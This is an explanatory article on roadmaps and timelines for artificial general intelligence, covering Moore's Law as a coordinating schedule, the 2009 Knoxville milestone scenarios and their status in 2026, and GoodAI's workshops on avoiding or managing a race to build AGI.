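# Roadmaps and timelines for artificial general intelligence

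## What a roadmap to general AI is

A roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a published document that orders the steps by which people might build AI with broadly human abilities, usually with intermediate goals and sometimes with dates. Researchers have written them since about 2008, and AI companies, forecasters and campaign groups now write them too. Some roadmaps cover the technical work, while others cover how to keep that work safe or slow it down. Their writers often hope that a shared picture of the future will help developers and governments coordinate, for instance by agreeing which safety measures should be ready before which capabilities. A public schedule also risks showing competitors how fast they have to move.

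### Artificial general intelligence

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. A pocket calculator far outdoes any person at arithmetic, but it is narrow because it can do nothing else. A single system that could work as a bookkeeper, a programmer and a lawyer to a professional standard would come close to AGI on most definitions. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

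The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, in an article on military technology that AI researchers overlooked for years. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed the same term in the early 2000s as a book title, according to a history of the term in Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Legg and his colleagues wanted a name for the field's original ambition, because by then people used "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters.

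Definitions have multiplied since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares eight of them. The founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work. In 2025, the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57 percent. The funder Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

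The disagreement became very public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that AGI's pioneers and advocates were divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that language models were already general in 2023. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need. People who write roadmaps to AGI therefore do not all mean the same thing by the term.

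### Roadmaps, milestones, timelines and scenarios

Industrial firms planned with roadmaps long before AI researchers did. The electronics company Motorola described its process in a 1987 article, and Phaal and Muller (2007) called roadmapping one of the most widely used techniques for managing innovation and strategy, both in firms and in countries.

*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, explains the method using the example of a fuel-efficient car. Planners start from a need rather than a solution they already like. They agree on what the car must achieve in mileage, reliability, safety and cost, and set targets, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. Next they choose the technology areas that could help, such as materials and engine controls, and turn the targets into requirements for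 each area. To reach 80 miles per gallon, for example, the engine's computer might have to adjust the engine every so many milliseconds. For each area, the planners list competing technologies, estimate when each will mature, and set the points at which they will choose one or drop one. A larger group then critiques the draft, and the planners revise it regularly.

The 60-mile target is a milestone, a stated intermediate achievement for judging progress. A milestone for AI might be a system that completes a research project without human help, but this is much vaguer than the mileage figure until somebody specifies the project and the pass mark.

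A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or a milestone will arrive, given as a date or a probability distribution. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that human labour would be fully automated by 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to two similar-sounding questions is a good reason to include the definition of AGI whenever quoting a date for it.

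A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and it can be useful without being likely. For example, Garcia and Bray suggest that the car's planners imagine one future where a big oil find makes fuel cheap and another where an oil shock makes it scarce, then look for needs common to both.

### How Moore's Law became a schedule

The best-known industrial roadmap grew out of a forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. He later lengthened the interval to two years. The forecast is known as Moore's Law, although no law of physics requires the doubling.

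The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, explains why the chip industry found Moore's law so useful. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the tools and materials for each. Changing one step is worth little unless the steps before and after it change too, so every firm has to plan years ahead without a clear view of what the others are doing. A common target lets each firm have its piece ready at the right time.

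The industry began to write the target down in the late 1980s, when US chip makers were losing ground to Japan. The US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American firms with a budget of $200 million a year. In November 1992, Moore chaired a three-day meeting in Irving, Texas, of about 200 people from industry, government and universities to work out a roadmap for the next 15 years. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked on the roadmap, describe it in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004). The smallest features on a chip were to shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.35 in 1995, 0.25 in 1998 and eventually 0.10 in 2007. The cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon was to fall from $4.00 to $3.50, and each stage of manufacturing had its own share of that budget. Eleven working groups turned the overall targets into requirements for their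 own areas. One group dealt with environment, safety and health, so the planners scheduled protective work alongside everything else.

When the industry renewed the roadmap in 1994, the coordinating committee assumed that chips would keep quadrupling in complexity every three years, the rate given by Moore's Law, until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but Spencer and Seidel report that nobody could agree on how much slower a pace to assume, so the committee kept Moore's Law. By then, people planned around the law by default, regardless of how accurate it was as a forecast.

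Flamm (2009) recounts in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that SEMATECH had set out to cut the gap between chip generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still had three-year steps, but the next generation came a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted two-year steps. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined the American one in producing an international version.

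### Reflexivity and race dynamics

Reflexivity is the effect of a published forecast or plan on the outcome it describes. Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Each chip maker expects its suppliers and rivals to reach the next generation on the published date and would lose customers by being late, so it spends what it must to be on time. The generation then arrives on schedule, and everyone trusts the schedule a little more. Mollick (2006) describes the same circle, in which predictions become production goals and meeting those goals seems to confirm the law. Reflexivity can also prevent the predicted outcome, as when a believable warning leads people to take precautions and the harm never comes.

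It is hard to know how much of the chip industry's progress the forecast itself caused. Flamm thinks that growing worldwide competition also pushed firms to move faster, although he considers the open coordination between them new and significant. Mody notes that people have kept reformulating Moore's Law to keep it accurate, which makes its record look better. The schedule was not neutral either. Moore later co-founded Intel, which depended on other companies to develop its materials and equipment. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his associates promoted the law and set up the roadmaps with this dependence in mind, and that their handling of the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

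Once the two-year cycle was established, it was hard to leave. New generations were so expensive that people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower cycle to protect profits. According to Flamm, firms did not act on these calls because none could slow down while its rivals would probably keep the same pace.

Race dynamics in AI are the pressure on competing developers or states to cut safety work in order to be first. For example, a company might want three more months to test a model but release it early because a rival is about to launch. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025. The timing shows that the competition is close, but it isn't by itself evidence that any of them cut testing short.

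The chip roadmap had advantages that AI mostly lacks. It mainly tracked a length, which anyone with the right instrument could measure. AI progress is measured by test scores, which can vary widely with the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software around the model and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

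Chip makers also had a large common interest in manufacturing technology. Garcia and Bray explain that the companies could cooperate on it while competing on designs and products. A US law from the 1980s helped by giving registered research consortia limited immunity from antitrust action. The leading AI companies, by contrast, compete over the capabilities that a joint AGI roadmap would have to schedule. They share more of an interest in avoiding accidents, so safety work is probably easier for them to plan together.

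The chip industry also kept revising its roadmap, at a cost of about $1 million a year. Spencer and Seidel admit that any roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written. Despite the revisions, the schedule slipped in the mid-2010s, when Intel delayed its next generation of chips and lengthened the interval between later ones, and MIT Technology Review reported that the industry was scrapping its roadmap.

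### Five kinds of document

People use the word "roadmap" for documents with different purposes. The Czech company GoodAI, on the web page of its *AI Roadmap Institute*, sorted them into two categories, one for how to reach general AI and one for safety and the years afterwards. It helps to divide them further, because predictions, promises and recommendations need to be tested in different ways.

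A research roadmap puts the technical problems on the way to AGI in order. In "Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" (2012), Sam Adams and colleagues proposed a range of tasks for judging progress, including learning unfamiliar video games and learning what a preschool child learns.

A forecast scenario is a story about what its writers expect or find plausible, which may be far from what they want. For example, AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research, with dates attached to events.

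A company target is a goal that a developer sets for its own work. For example, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a target is partly a forecast, but the company also controls much of the work needed to meet it, and its announcement reaches staff, investors and rivals.

A safety roadmap schedules protective work. The AI company Anthropic published one in 2026, with goals for its own security and safety measures.

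A prescriptive plan proposes what others should do. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, calls on governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. A forecast is bad if there is no good reason to believe it, but a plan like this can be good even if its writers doubt that anyone will adopt it.

### Five questions to ask of a roadmap

Whether any of these documents can help people coordinate on safety depends largely on the answers to five questions.

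1. **Can outsiders check its milestones?** "AI that does most economically valuable work" leaves room for endless argument. A given score on a named test, under conditions fixed in advance, leaves much less. If only the developer can see the evidence, then rivals and governments have to take its word.

2. **Whom does it bind?** The chip roadmap had no legal force. Even so, SEMATECH organised its programmes around it, and the US government used it in setting priorities for research funding. A forecast binds nobody, and a company can usually withdraw a target that it set for itself.

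3. **What follows when a milestone is met or missed?** Garcia and Bray's car planners know in advance when they will drop a technology that has fallen behind. An AI developer could likewise commit itself to stricter security once its models can do most of its research. If nothing follows, the milestone is only a marker of time passing.

4. **Does it push rivals towards caution or haste?** The same date can do both. "AGI by 2028" gives a regulator a deadline for preparing and gives a competitor a date to beat. Researchers have built game models of AI races to work out when each effect wins.

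5. **Did anyone act on it?** The writers of the 1992 chip roadmap concluded that the industry's investment was out of balance between manufacturing and areas such as design, testing and packaging. SEMATECH's board ordered new work in the neglected areas the following year. A decision of that sort is much better evidence of influence than the number of people who read or praised the document.

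## Research roadmaps and their milestones, 2008 to 2022

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), one of the first roadmaps to a human-level machine, proposed copying the brain. It drew on a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed how to scan a particular brain in detail and run a software model of it. The model would have to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which one state leads to the next, could be enough to build the model, even if nobody could explain how those parts produce intelligence.

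In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom tried to keep their speculation testable. They adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who designs an untested technology should list the uncertain assumptions and propose experiments to reduce the uncertainty. They considered emulation a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has described work on an updated edition of the roadmap.

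### The Knoxville workshop

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to work on the missing measure of progress. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) set out the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought that the greatest obstacle to progress, apart from the technical problems, was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results. There were nearly as many designs for AGI as researchers. Almost every project that gave its AI a robotic or virtual body had built that body itself, and other groups could seldom repeat the work. The workshop's participants therefore treated the people pursuing AGI as potential collaborators, and their roadmap does not describe a race between them.

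The group took its goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do, and he thought real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid tasks.

Participants had proposed tests before the meeting, but they could not agree on what order to put them in. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning usually wanted a system to master perception and movement before language. Those who worked with logic preferred to start with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favoured some approaches over others. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, report that each participant argued for the roadmap that suited their own system.

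The group settled on a landscape of human development from birth to adulthood, with landmarks that researchers could reach by different routes. It had two axes, with full human-level intelligence at the far end of both. One axis followed the psychologist Jean Piaget, whose stages run from an infant's senses and movements, through language and basic logic, to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other followed Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people and from cultural tools such as books and calculators.

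This was a sensible way to keep everyone involved, but it made the roadmap much less useful for planning. Unlike the chip industry's roadmap, the Knoxville landscape had no dates or assigned tasks. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the organisers were disappointed to have found something like a mountain range, where it is hard to tell from the bottom which route up is easiest.

### The required capabilities

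The group adapted its requirements from two lists by AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray. The first has eight items and describes the conditions under which an AGI should work. The environment should be complex, changeable and open-ended, with patterns at several timescales and other agents whose actions matter. Tasks should be varied and new. The system should have limited computing power and limited ways to interact with the world, and it should exist continuously for a long time.

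The second list has 12 requirements for the system itself. It must take on new tasks without reprogramming. It must use symbols, and combine knowledge from particular senses with large bodies of general knowledge. It also needs beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive, layered knowledge for controlling its behaviour, and knowledge about its own thinking. It should be able to deliberate briefly or at length, learn in many ways, and keep learning gradually while it works.

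Adams and colleagues then listed 14 areas of human competence:

- perception, attention and memory
- physical action, planning and reasoning
- learning, communication and handling quantities
- social interaction, emotion and motivation
- modelling oneself and others
- building or creating things

They called this an intuitive aid for inventing tests, meant to keep researchers from choosing only tasks that their own test environment made easy.

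### The seven scenarios

A "scenario" in the Knoxville paper is a kind of test made up of tasks in a specified environment. Adams and colleagues announced seven scenarios and described six in detail. The seventh landmark on their map is Nilsson's goal.

1. General video-game learning tests whether one system can teach itself many games, including some that its developers have never seen. It receives only the picture, sound and score, acts through the controller, and has no access to the game's internal state. The games could range from something simpler than Pong to shooters and flight simulators.

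2. Preschool learning tests a young child's mixture of perception, movement, language and social understanding, in a robot or a virtual character. In one task, Ben moves a ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the system must work out where Sam thinks the ball is.

3. Reading comprehension takes a system through the grade-school reading curriculum and its normal assessments. It starts with picture books, where the pictures carry much of the story, and goes on to judging an author's purpose and spotting misinformation.

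4. Story or scene comprehension tests the connection between seeing and telling. The system might describe a film in words, or turn a written story into a film.

5. School learning places a virtual student in a real high-school class. Equipment or hidden staff can handle vision and speech for it. The test is whether it makes academic progress, studies in a sensible way and gets on with its classmates.

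6. The Wozniak test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, sends a robot into an unfamiliar home to make coffee. It must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and equipment, and make the coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. Adams and colleagues thought that a 10-year-old could manage this in most homes after a week of practice.

7. Nilsson's employment test is the destination, where AI can do most of the tasks that people do for pay.

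The group also proposed a rough measure of progress. If a system did well on tasks covering 25 percent of the competence areas in several scenarios, its creators could claim interesting progress. At 50 percent the progress would be very substantial, and at 90 percent they would be close to the goal. The group left most of the tasks and scoring rules for later. It chose not to build the roadmap around a competition, because that would force the organisers to rank the tasks and would discourage researchers who preferred another order.

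### What later roadmaps specified

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, who worked at Facebook, put their milestones in order. They designed a simple text world for training an AI called the Learner. A scripted program called the Teacher sets the Learner tasks in this world, which is also scripted. The Learner sends and receives only streams of bits and gets a reward of 1 or −1.

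At first the Teacher rewards the Learner for repeating characters and words, then for issuing commands such as "turn left" that have the intended effect. Next the Learner learns that "move two times" means moving and then moving again. To find an apple, it must follow a simple algorithm, repeatedly moving and looking until an apple appears. Later it learns to ask the Teacher for directions, because this is faster than wandering. Once it can learn efficiently, it meets real people and reads the internet.

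Mikolov and colleagues wanted to score Learners by how many new tasks they completed in a fixed time. The final test would differ considerably from the practice sessions. For example, the Teacher might speak a new language, or the Learner might have to trade goods without having encountered the rules of commerce. Outsiders could check results on such a test much more easily than progress across the Knoxville landscape. However, the researchers had no concrete proposal for how to build the Learner. They suspected that it would need a long-term memory for skills and a structure that could grow.

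They thought it premature to discuss whether AI would be "friendly". They expected that making such machines competitive with people would take years, if not decades, leaving enough time to discuss any existential threat. They named no milestone at which that discussion should begin, although their reasoning depends on a timeline.

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), a much larger American effort, dealt mainly with institutions and money. It reported on three workshops with 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners. More than 500 people attended a public meeting on a preliminary version. Participants set milestones for five, 10 and 15 years on the way to goals for 2040. Some milestones were vague, such as handling unexpected situations "gracefully", but others were numerical. For example, users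 were to do at least 20 percent of the work of maintaining and extending an AI system simply by interacting with it within five years, and at least 80 percent within 10.

Gil and Selman asked for long-term federal funding, including for national research centres that would each support about 100 faculty members, 200 engineers and 500 students. They wanted open data and software because companies held resources that universities could not rebuild. They also wanted the government to encourage work on AI safety engineering and ethics. They argued that investment would help the US take the lead over its international competitors. Germany had allocated 3 billion euros to AI, and China was planning a national laboratory with a budget of $1 billion a year.

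In 2020 the US National Science Foundation, which had supported the roadmap, began funding AI institutes at roughly $20 million each over five years. The institutes resemble the proposed centres on a much smaller scale, although it is hard to tell how much the roadmap influenced them. Gil and Selman expected AI to be far from general even after 20 years, a forecast that already looks much too cautious with 13 of those years left.

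In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals and plan over both short and long periods. He proposed a design built around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next. It would learn largely by observation and predict in abstract terms. For example, it might predict that a falling cup will break without predicting where each piece will land. LeCun described the machine's internal design, which Mikolov and colleagues had left open, but he did not set out a sequence of tests.

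Richard Sutton and colleagues published the Alberta Plan in the same year. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI that keeps learning after its release, describes the plan as a long-term programme for building agents capable of sustained, open-ended learning. The plan has 12 steps, starting with continual learning in a simple setting. Like LeCun's proposal, it reflects one school of thought, so it avoids the Knoxville group's compromises but gives researchers from other schools little reason to follow it.

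### A better guide than forecasts?

In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice noted that several of the most impressive advances of the previous decade had been in video games, reading and grade-school tasks, three areas that covered more than half of the 2009 Knoxville roadmap. Their examples included DeepMind's game-playing systems and an early OpenAI language model. They concluded that the roadmap had been a much better guide to progress than forecasts, for which they cited a survey of experts published in 2011.

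They added that the amount of true progress was debatable and that progress along the roadmap was uncertain. Caution is also warranted because they did not score the roadmap and the forecasts by a common method, and many of the dates in the survey were still in the future. It is also easier to name an area where AI will improve than to say when it will reach human level. DeepMind's StarCraft system, for example, was an advance in video games, but it had trained for StarCraft and could not take up an unfamiliar game and learn it.

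Gruetzemacher and Paradice also argued for a new kind of workshop, in which 15 to 20 experts would spend four half-day sessions drawing a network of possible routes connecting technologies to milestones. They expected this to handle many intersecting paths better than the method used in 2009. Meanwhile, GoodAI's AI Roadmap Institute had started comparing existing roadmaps.

### The seven scenarios in 2026

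By late 2026, AI had met one of the seven scenarios, partly met four and not met two. These counts are judgements, because hardly anyone has run the tests as Adams and colleagues wrote them.

AI has essentially met the reading scenario. GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing when Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with a well-educated adult, a standard well above that of grade-school assessments.

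The milestone of general video-game learning has been partly met. GPT-6 Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles shows that a model with the right supporting software can work out the rules of simple new games by trial and error. Richer games are harder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but with help from software that read the game's memory, which the Knoxville rules forbid. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced that November, comes closer to meeting the rules. It watches the screen, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can follow instructions in some games it was not trained on. It is still some way from winning at everything from Pong to a flight simulator.

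The milestone for story and scene comprehension has also been partly met. Models can describe films and generate short ones from written descriptions, but they interpret images less reliably than text. GPT-5 scored only four out of 10 for vision in the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, though later models are better. Nobody seems to have run the proposed comparison with children on identical stories and scenes.

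Current models can easily handle the academic half of the school scenario. In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think wrote proofs that met the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. But the scenario requires a system to start from a few basic concepts and learn the rest from the textbook. A language model has already learned the textbook's material before the first lesson, so a high mark does not show that it learned anything in class. Its effect on classmates would need a separate trial.

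The preschool learning scenario has been partly met for virtual characters but not met for robots. Language models can answer written questions like the one about Sam and the ball. Robots still cannot match a young child's ability to copy a new movement or to try an unfamiliar activity with an adult's guidance.

As of November 2026, no robot had publicly passed the Wozniak test. In 2025, robots from the company Physical Intelligence cleaned kitchens in unfamiliar homes, which requires some of the same skills. To pass the test by making coffee, a robot would also have to talk with the householder, find the equipment, and handle hot liquid.

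No system has passed Nilsson's employment test either, although AI is much closer on computer work than on other work. Some systems can now complete, with little supervision, new office tasks that take several hours. But most paid tasks also involve things like lifting, repairing, driving or caring for someone, and Nilsson wanted a system that could learn a job as an employee does.

By the group's own measure, current AI has probably passed 50 percent in the scenarios that don't require a body, but it is far from 90 percent across all the scenarios.

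### Passing milestones by another route

Deep learning has produced systems that are excellent with language and mathematics but still poor at working in an unfamiliar kitchen. This would have surprised many people in Knoxville, because deep learning was expected to begin with perception and movement. Mikolov and colleagues wanted the Learner to finish kindergarten before it read the internet, whereas language models were trained on much of the internet first and learned to converse afterwards. Their example of what a kindergarten graduate might do was to help an elderly woman exercise by finding her a yoga video and suggesting a walk to the shops, which a chatbot with a search engine can now do.

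Adams and colleagues were right not to fix an order for the landmarks. On their terms, a system that can really do the task has reached the landmark, whatever route it took.

The method an AI system uses to pass a milestone affects what the result implies about its other abilities. Children's abilities tend to develop together, so a child who can discuss a novel can almost certainly find a cup in a cupboard, but the same inference fails for a language model. When an AI system passes a milestone by an unexpected method, the result is still good evidence that it can do the task, but much weaker evidence about the neighbouring abilities the milestone was meant to represent.

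Passing a test is sometimes weak evidence even of skill at the task tested. Mikolov and colleagues warned that a machine with a large enough table of memorised answers would appear to have learned a skill if the test overlapped with its training. Adams and colleagues worried that a bundle of narrow programs could pass by switching to the right one for each task. New tasks are the best protection against both problems, and the ARC-AGI-3 result makes it hard to attribute all success to memory.

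Learning on the job is a clearer gap. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, and in June 2026 *Position* still argued that deployed systems should learn continually. It cites an experiment in which two of the most widely used training algorithms were unsuitable for adjusting their own learning rate, even in a simple continual task. The Knoxville group had listed learning while working among its 12 requirements, but a model can pass several of the group's scenarios without it.

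Safety measures tied to milestones may come too late if the milestones are reached out of order. A government that had planned in 2012 to regulate AI once a robot could get through preschool, assuming that expert reasoning would come later, would still be waiting to act. The levels of AGI that companies published in later years also put abilities in an order that could be wrong. It is safer to test directly for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and to tie safety measures to that ability, whether or not the steps expected before it have been reached.

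## The AI Roadmap Institute and race avoidance, 2016 to 2020

The researchers who met in Knoxville in 2009 saw one another as potential collaborators. By 2017, the Prague company GoodAI worried that people building AGI would become rivals and neglect safety to win. It held workshops on the problem, ran a prize contest for solutions and drew a roadmap of how a race might unfold.

Marek Rosa founded GoodAI in 2014 with $10 million of his own, after his studio's video games had sold well. In AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), he said the money was enough to do basic research without having to launch a product within a year or two. The company had spent much of the previous year on a research roadmap, a list of skills its AI would need, ordered so that each built on the ones before it. Each skill was also an open research problem, so GoodAI could hand some to outside researchers and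 hobbyists.

GoodAI was also drafting what it called a futuristic roadmap, covering safety, society and the economy. The roadmap would set out the risks the company expected and how it planned to reduce them. Rosa, who believed that "cooperation always wins out over competition", hoped that this openness would build trust among developers.

### An institute for comparing roadmaps

GoodAI introduced the AI Roadmap Institute in December 2016 at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The institute had two categories of roadmap, research and safety, and GoodAI was writing one of each for itself.

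Rosa explained the method in the abstract of a talk. The institute would describe each group's roadmap in terms that did not depend on any particular AI design, then combine the roadmaps in a single visual summary. The summary would show where the roadmaps branched or converged, which stages needed new research, and where safety problems still lacked solutions. It would also give examples of skills and testable milestones. The institute planned to update the summary constantly, and other groups could suggest additions.

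This could have helped supply the common framework that the Knoxville group had found missing. Two groups with very different designs might have found that they both needed the same missing piece.

GoodAI called the institute independent, but most of its staff, including its executive director, Jan Feyereisl, worked for GoodAI. Outside collaborators and advisers included José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, Julian Togelius and Brenden Lake of New York University, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, and Ryota Kanai, who ran the Japanese company Araya.

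The institute's stated purpose was "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence". GoodAI's list of its events includes a session in Berlin on 10 May 2017 about how to get to general AI fast. Less than three weeks later, the institute held a workshop on preventing a race to build it. The two aims are compatible if safety work speeds up as much as the rest of AI development, but GoodAI had an interest in believing that it would, because it was trying to build AGI.

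### The Prague workshop

Six people met at GoodAI's head office on 29 May 2017 to work out how to keep general AI research from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety and rush to deploy a powerful but unsafe system. Feyereisl, Olga Afanasjeva, Marek Havrda and Martin Poliak worked for GoodAI, Martin Holec came from Masaryk University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

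*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) assumed that the first mover's advantage would be decisive, because the first general AI would become more capable at an exponential rate and others would struggle to catch up. A developer who believes this has a strong reason to skip a month of safety tests, because the delay could give a rival a lasting lead.

The group drew roadmaps in two ways. The first shows a sequence of states of affairs along a line read from top to bottom. The actors with the most influence on each state appear around it, along with the actions they might take and the risk factors. The example covered the period before anyone has AGI.

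The second is a graph in which each point is a state and each link is a decision by one of the main actors, such as a company, a government or a rogue group. GoodAI drew its example before the workshop. It starts when an imaginary company, C1, develops the first AGI, and marks good outcomes in green, bad ones in red and those in between in orange.

A roadmap drawn as a single line is easy to read, but it shows only one future. With a branching graph, people can trace a bad outcome back to the decision that led to it. But ten yes-or-no decisions in a row produce 1,024 paths, so anyone who draws such a graph has to leave out nearly all of them. GoodAI aimed only for a few vivid examples.

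The participants then ran into a problem with timescales, because a roadmap for the next few years looks very different from one for the next century. They suggested using probabilities instead of choosing between the two. For example, what roadmap should people draw if there is a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it takes 15 to 400 years?

They left this question open, and the figures were an illustration, not a forecast. If spread evenly within each period, the odds are about 1.7% a year until 2032 and about 0.2% a year after that. A sensible plan would begin with measures that are cheap or take a long time to prepare, and put off expensive ones that only make sense if AGI is close.

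Developers also disagree about how soon AGI will come, which causes further problems. Afanasjeva and colleagues compared the situation to the story of the boy who cried wolf, because early warnings that turn out to be wrong can damage trust between developers, safety researchers and investors, who may then ignore a correct warning. People who think AGI is far away may also underestimate the risk that a rogue actor will deploy an unsafe system.

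The other difficulty was viewpoint. The same race looks different to a company, a government and a rogue group, so the participants listed the possible actors and actions and tried out several perspectives. When they worked through the actors' dilemmas, they often found that cooperation would spread safety measures and make the race less severe. They made several proposals for encouraging it:

- Start with cooperation where little is at stake, such as developing talent together, and build trust from there.
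- Work together on safety problems that already matter, such as bias and making AI systems interpretable. Developers who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree that these need solving.
- Do safety research openly, and test ideas on working prototypes as well as in theory.
- Offer free, anonymous access to safety research, as a kind of "AI safety helpline". Developers could get help without revealing who they were or what they were building.
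- Keep alliances open to new members and let them enter gradually, beginning with issues that matter little to their competitive position.

The proposal to work on present-day problems is probably the strongest, because it doesn't depend on settling the argument about timelines. The helpline would remove one obstacle to asking for advice, the fear of giving away secrets. It would do little for a company that already knows the safe course but thinks it can't risk the delay. If callers are anonymous, it is also hard to check whether they follow the advice.

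Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that some forms of cooperation might seem intuitive but make AI less safe, citing a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

### From avoiding the race to managing it

GoodAI and the institute held a larger workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. The 14 participants included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports work on existential risk, and researchers from Cambridge, the University of Tokyo and Peking University.

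Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote in their account of the meeting that it might be better to manage the race than to avoid it, because competition can make people focus and bring out the best solutions. GoodAI therefore decided to look for a new title for its planned contest on "AI Race Avoidance". Rosa and colleagues also worried that alarm in the media would lead to overregulation. This view suited GoodAI's interests as a company building AGI, but it may also have made the project more attractive to other developers.

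The Tokyo group was more careful than the Prague one about the first mover's advantage, treating it as one assumption among several and listing counter-assumptions. It assumed that companies in 2017 were competing for talent and for steadily better narrow AI, and that this was not a winner-take-all race. In perhaps 15 years, there might be a widely recognised, winner-take-all race to a self-improving AGI. Alternatively, self-improvement might bring diminishing returns. General AI might also be a "Swiss Army knife" of narrow expert systems with different owners, which would leave power more balanced.

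The widely recognised race began earlier than expected. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (September 2025) expected the race between the United States and China to intensify. It is still uncertain whether the winner would take all.

Rosa and colleagues concluded that it "needs to be okay to come second". This is a useful goal for an agreement, because a developer that expects to do well in second place has much less reason to cut its testing short. They also proposed a thought experiment in which developers write the rules as if they would not be the first to build transformative AI, or would not be involved at all. Such rules would probably be fairer, but in practice the leading developers have a good idea of where they stand.

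In June 2018, GoodAI returned to the question of incentives at a workshop in Berlin, organised with the Aspen Institute Germany and the Estonian Embassy. Two people from Microsoft and one from the German armed forces' planning office attended. According to GoodAI's *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018), individuals might cooperate in return for a digital "bill of rights" that gave them some control over AI. Businesses and states would want a share of the wealth and knowledge that a joint effort could produce. The reward might at first be access to larger markets, and later a much wider range of resources.

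The report also lists the fear of being left behind as a reason for businesses and states to cooperate, but the same fear is also a reason to race. Fear favours cooperation only if an alliance looks likely to move faster than a company working alone, or if members can keep outsiders from getting ahead.

### The General AI Challenge

GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge in February 2017, with a $5 million fund for prizes over several years. In the first round, which was technical, entrants built AI agents that exchanged bytes with a text environment and were meant to use learned skills to pick up new ones faster. The tasks drew on work by Marco Baroni and colleagues, two years after Baroni had helped design the Teacher and the Learner at Facebook. GoodAI's *Round results* records that the jury found no winner and split the $7,000 second prize among four finalists.

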